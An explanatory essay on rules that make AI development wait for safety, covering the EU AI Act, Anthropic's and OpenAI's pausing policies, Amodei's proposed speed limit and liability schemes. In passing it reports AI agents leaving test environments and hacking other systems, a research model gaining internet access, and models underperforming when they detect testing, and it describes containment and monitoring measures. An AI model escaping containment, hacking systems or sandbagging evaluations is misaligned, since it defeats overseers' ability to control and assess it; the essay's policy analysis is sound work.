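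It may be better never to teach a model dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data, and they lacked much of the dangerous knowledge even after retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. But they could use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt, so filtering is less useful for a model that can search the web.

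Filtering produces a general-purpose model with a gap in its knowledge, which is still far from a narrow model. The gap may be enough protection when a danger depends on specialised facts. Filtering would work much less well against hacking, which depends mostly on ordinary programming skills.

### Which tasks need breadth

Narrow AI is a good choice when the question is always the same, there is plenty of data, and someone can check the answers. Weather forecasting, predicting protein shapes and many kinds of medical screening meet these conditions. For these tasks, a society that was cautious about general-purpose AI would lose little, and might gain if developers put more money into specialised tools. Such tools still need precautions in dangerous fields such as virus design.

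Narrow AI can't replace an assistant whose main attraction is that people can ask it for anything, including jobs that nobody had foreseen.

Many valuable tasks, such as diagnosis, translation and programming, fall between these extremes because they have a narrow purpose but draw on broad knowledge. The best tools for them now usually rely on general-purpose models. Michaud and colleagues explain that whether narrow versions could match them depends on where a language model's ability comes from. If the model is mostly a large collection of separate skills, developers should eventually be able to extract the ones they want. If its ability comes from a single general method of thinking, an equally strong narrow model may be very hard to make. Nobody knows yet which account is closer to the truth.

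Scientific research is the most important uncertain case, since much of the hope for advanced AI is hope for new cures. Aguirre thinks human scientists can supply the general intelligence while AI supplies the specialised tools, but concedes that cures would take longer, which is "a real cost". Aguirre adds that if some benefits require AGI, almost everyone will still receive them after a wait. That is too optimistic if the wait is long, because many people who are now old or ill would die first.

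How much longer cures would take with only narrow AI depends on what slows medicine down. Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory research and eight years of trials. If narrow tools cut the research to two years, the drug would arrive after 10 years. If a general-purpose system cut it to six months, the drug would arrive after 8.5 years, only 18 months sooner. The difference would be much larger if general-purpose AI could also shorten the trials, for example by predicting side effects so reliably that regulators accepted smaller trials, or if it found cures that human scientists with narrow tools would have missed.

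## Rules that make development wait for safety

People who agree that capability should wait for safety still have to decide who waits, for what evidence, and who ends the wait. A rule that settles these questions has four parts, which American drug law illustrates:

- The **trigger** brings the rule into force. For drugs, it is a company's plan to sell one.
- The **safety condition** is what the company has to show, such as good results in trials.
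- The **judge**, which for drugs is the FDA, decides whether the company has shown it.
- The **consequence** is what happens if it hasn't. Without the FDA's approval, the company can't sell the drug.

A rule that lacks one of these parts may delay nothing. The 2023 open letter named a trigger, training a system more powerful than GPT-4, but nobody had the power to enforce it. The pause in police use that Relins and Birks propose has all four parts, but it covers only deployment. Rules for AI developers also have to cover models that no customer has used yet, which is much harder.

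### The EU AI Act and its computing threshold

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause large-scale harm, its provider must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

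The main trigger for these heavier duties is the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure that the Commission treats as a sign of generality. A common estimate of a language model's training computation is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would fall below the threshold if trained on 10 trillion tokens (about 6 × 10^24 operations) but exceed it if trained on 20 trillion (about 1.2 × 10^25).

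Computing power is a convenient stand-in for generality because generality has no natural unit and nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers know before training starts roughly how much computing power they will use, and an inspector can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. More computing power also usually lets a network learn more of the skills in its training text.

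However, the threshold misses some dangerous models. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train today would take about 2.2 × 10^24 in two years. The presumption would no longer apply to it, although it would be just as capable. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem, which doesn't change the amount of computation counted for training. And a narrow program can be dangerous with very little computation, like the one that designed nerve agents.

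The law provides ways to correct some of these errors. A company above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. But somebody first has to notice that a model below the threshold is dangerous, which is the problem the threshold was meant to solve.

The safety condition is vaguer than the trigger, because the law does not specify how much risk is too much. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They set the standard for acceptable risk and are the first to judge whether a model meets it.

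The Commission supervises them, and on 2 August 2026 it gained powers to enforce the rules. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* explains that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But unlike a drug company, an AI company doesn't need approval before release.

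The law is weakest on unreleased models. It exempts models still used only for research, although a company must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It also covers some internal use, but only for risks from models that get around human oversight.

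That gap matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because of the research exemption, according to an October article in The Next Web. If they are right, European law can delay a model's sale but not its development.

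### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels", each with its own protections. If a model reached a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the matching protections ready. Otherwise, Anthropic wrote, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The policy therefore had all four parts, with Anthropic judging its own compliance.

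Anthropic then changed the details several times, as the version history kept by Anthropic (2026) records:

- In October 2024, it extended the time between full evaluations from three months to six. It also dropped a requirement to leave a fixed safety margin between current models and the danger level, because the science of evaluation was too immature to support one. It admitted that one round of tests had been three days late and that others had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities.
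- In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below.
- In May 2025, it decided that its next level of security did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

Each change had reasonable arguments for it, and less frequent tests may well have been better tests. But the changes also show how easily a company can adjust a condition it set for itself. The main promise remained in place until early 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

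Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this update the policy's most significant yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change by arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet that second standard alone. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current on Anthropic's policy page (2026) in December.

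It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model:

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

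Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits that it is hard to apply.

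Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing alone in that case, but it is no longer obliged to.

Critics see this as a broken promise. An Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. On the LessWrong copy of the post, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some outsiders now trust no AI company's safety commitments.

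The defence is right about the text, but that text let Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause if competitors didn't pause, which is when such a promise matters most. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it was needed, since by its own account no developer had yet had to pause while others continued with weak protections.

The current policy mainly requires documents. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision about each report and the plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors being dangerous too. In some cases outside experts must see an almost complete version of the report, and they can publish criticism but can't stop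 a model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic did wait

OpenAI slowed model development in the summer of 2026 because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many other jobs involving Astra also had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure computers.

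OpenAI also tightened its conditions for running these models. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

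These measures did not prevent another incident. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

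OpenAI has also introduced **safety cases**, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a stated use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A safety case might claim that an agent can't reach the internet during training. The evidence could be a map of the network and the results of repeated attempts to break out, and a reviewer could challenge any step of the argument. Safety cases suit general-purpose models better than a fixed list of tests because the developer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient.

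But the value of a safety case depends on the people who review it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. OpenAI reviews its own safety cases, and it has commercial reasons to find them convincing.

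Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, putting off the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

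Anthropic delayed training on its own nine months after giving up its promise to pause even if other developers did not. This weakens the argument it gave in February, at least for short delays. A company can apparently withstand a six-week delay, though Amodei points out that this is a long time when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The US government has asked for less. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

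### Amodei's speed limit

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the frontier companies also prefer the milder word "pacing". The letter included no trigger or deadline for slowing down, but a later rule requiring a slowdown would need such tools.

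Amodei (2026) outlined such a rule in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and again before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. If a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, the government could block its release or even its training. Parekh describes this as close to a licence to train.

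Amodei also wants companies to have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each AI speeds up the creation of a better one. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reported that Anthropic is starting with a 14-day wait. The company can still use the new model for safety and security research during that time.

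The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because the company could keep using its older model. Suppose the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one. In a wait of *w* days, the company gets as much done with the old model as it would in *w*/*s* days with the new one, so it loses *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by 7 days and a 90-day wait by 45. If it increases the speed by only a quarter, the delays are about 3 and 18 days. The rule therefore has the useful property of slowing a company most when AI is speeding up research most.

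In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that Claude would need six more generations to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but the real delay would be only 42 days if each model doubled the speed of research. On the same assumption, 90-day waits would cause a delay of nine months. Häggström is right that the shorter wait would add little time, though Amodei presents it only as a first small step. Neither wait has a safety condition. Each gives researchers time to find a problem, but ends on schedule unless another rule or the company itself holds the model back.

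### A delay until 2040, or a limit on capability

The AI Futures Project would slow development much more. According to Axios, the project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 depends on the United States and China agreeing to a verified slowdown. Several companies in different countries would advance slowly and share everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

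A date is easier to enforce than a judgement about safety, but it may be too late or too early, since researchers could solve the main problems by 2035 or still not have solved them in 2040. The international checks matter more than the date, because enforcing a limit based on evidence would also require them.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed such a limit on the same day as Amodei's essay. Under their plan, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. But Parekh points out that the proposal has no role for government and no means of enforcement, so it lacks an independent judge of the safeguards and a clear consequence for exceeding the limit.

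OpenAI's suggested measure is **perplexity**, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. If the probabilities vary, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean. Probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 have a geometric mean of 1/4, so they give a perplexity of 4. The measure is attractive because pre-training improves it directly and developers can calculate it with little compute.

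A few days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he had three criticisms. First, perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For example, two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned to work as an agent. Second, perplexity is easy to game, since a developer might train a model in a way that worsened its score on the test text without making it less useful. Third, a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions. That would be unfortunate, because this is the kind of training OpenAI had to pause in August.

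### Making developers pay for harm

Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Under strict liability, people who are harmed don't have to prove that the developer was careless. "Safe harbours" would protect developers of more limited and controllable systems, giving companies a reason to build those instead.

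Under liability, the company weighs the danger itself, so no regulator has to decide how long it should wait. Suppose launching a system now instead of next year would earn an extra £2 billion but add a 1% chance of causing £500 billion of damage. The expected damage is £5 billion, so a company liable for all the damage would wait.

But a company worth £100 billion can't pay £500 billion. It can lose at most £100 billion, and a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of £1 billion, so it would launch. Compulsory insurance would help, since insurers would want evidence of safety before taking on the risk, but liability would still work only for harms that a company or its insurer could pay for.

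Besides liability, Aguirre wants hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and safety guarantees for the most dangerous systems before anyone develops them. Amodei considered limits on computing power in September but now prefers capability thresholds, because they give companies a reason to make their models safer. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but they apply equally to careful and careless developers.

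### Objections to making developers wait

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Established companies sometimes welcome rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. The plan partly addresses this concern by covering only companies near the frontier, so small firms would be exempt and the leaders would have to wait with each new model. But a challenger would face the same costs just as it caught up, probably with less money to pay them. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the plan to hurt the company much. The rise is consistent with Sacks's suspicion, but also with a belief that safer AI will sell better. The best protection against capture is to keep companies from choosing their own judges or writing the thresholds.

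**Antitrust law** is a more immediate problem for voluntary agreements, because competitors usually can't legally agree to hold back a product. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that made every company wait would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with rivals. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together for such a law. OpenAI's plan for limits agreed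 between developers is therefore more exposed to antitrust claims than Amodei's plan for legislation.

Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets developers back 45 days per generation, and four generations would use up a six-month lead. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China to protect the lead, along with cooperation on safety. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, but export controls give China a reason to distrust a joint slowdown. Aguirre is more hopeful about verification. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so inspectors could track the chips even if they couldn't find every training run. That makes an agreement more feasible, though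 compliance would be harder to verify for chips that countries already have.

Companies can also game thresholds by stopping just short of a limit, training for a favourable test score or redefining the limit as they get close. Models can undermine thresholds too, by underperforming when they detect that they are being tested. Computing power is difficult to fake but only loosely related to danger, while tests of dangerous abilities measure the right thing but are easier to manipulate. Combining several measures would help, as would having evaluators inside the companies watch how staff use the models. Whoever judges whether a limit has been crossed would also need the power to act when the measures disagree.

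### Which rules have delayed a system

The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026. The AI Futures Project's plan is an international agreement with many parts, so it does not fit neatly into one row.

| Rule or decision | Trigger | Safety condition | Judge | Consequence | Delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Company, supervised by the Commission | Fines or limits on sale | None known |
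| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to early 2026 | Dangerous ability | Matching safeguards | Anthropic | Pause | No pause reported |
| Anthropic's current policy | "Highly capable" model, plus a clear lead or careful competitors | Contain catastrophic risk, or match competitors' protections | Anthropic | Delay | None reported |
| OpenAI's pauses | Incidents and signs of Critical hacking ability | Better containment and monitoring | OpenAI | Training stops | Two weeks, then 11 days |
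| OpenAI's November rules | Move to staff use or release | Pass a safety review | OpenAI | Model does not advance | None reported |
| Anthropic's November delay | Start of the next training run | Better security and alignment | Anthropic | Training starts later | At least six weeks |
| Amodei's proposed law | Capability threshold | Matching safety and security | Government agency | No training or release | Not law |
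| OpenAI's proposed limits | Agreed lead over human ability | Adequate safeguards | Not specified | Limit stays in place | Not adopted |
| Aguirre's liability | Harm by an autonomous, general and highly capable system | None fixed in advance | Courts | Damages | Not law |

Every delay in the table was a company's own decision, and the longest known so far is about six weeks. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, but a written rule also contributed to the August one, because OpenAI had defined a Critical level for hacking before Astra approached it. Without that definition, the company might have found it easier to treat Astra as just another improvement.

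The EU AI Act, Anthropic's current policy and the White House accord have so far mainly produced documents, tests and audits. These can expose a weak safety argument, but someone still has to act on the findings. Of the three, only the EU AI Act gives an outside body the power to keep a model off the market. Amodei's proposal would extend that power to training, but it would need Congress's support and, in practice, the president's signature.
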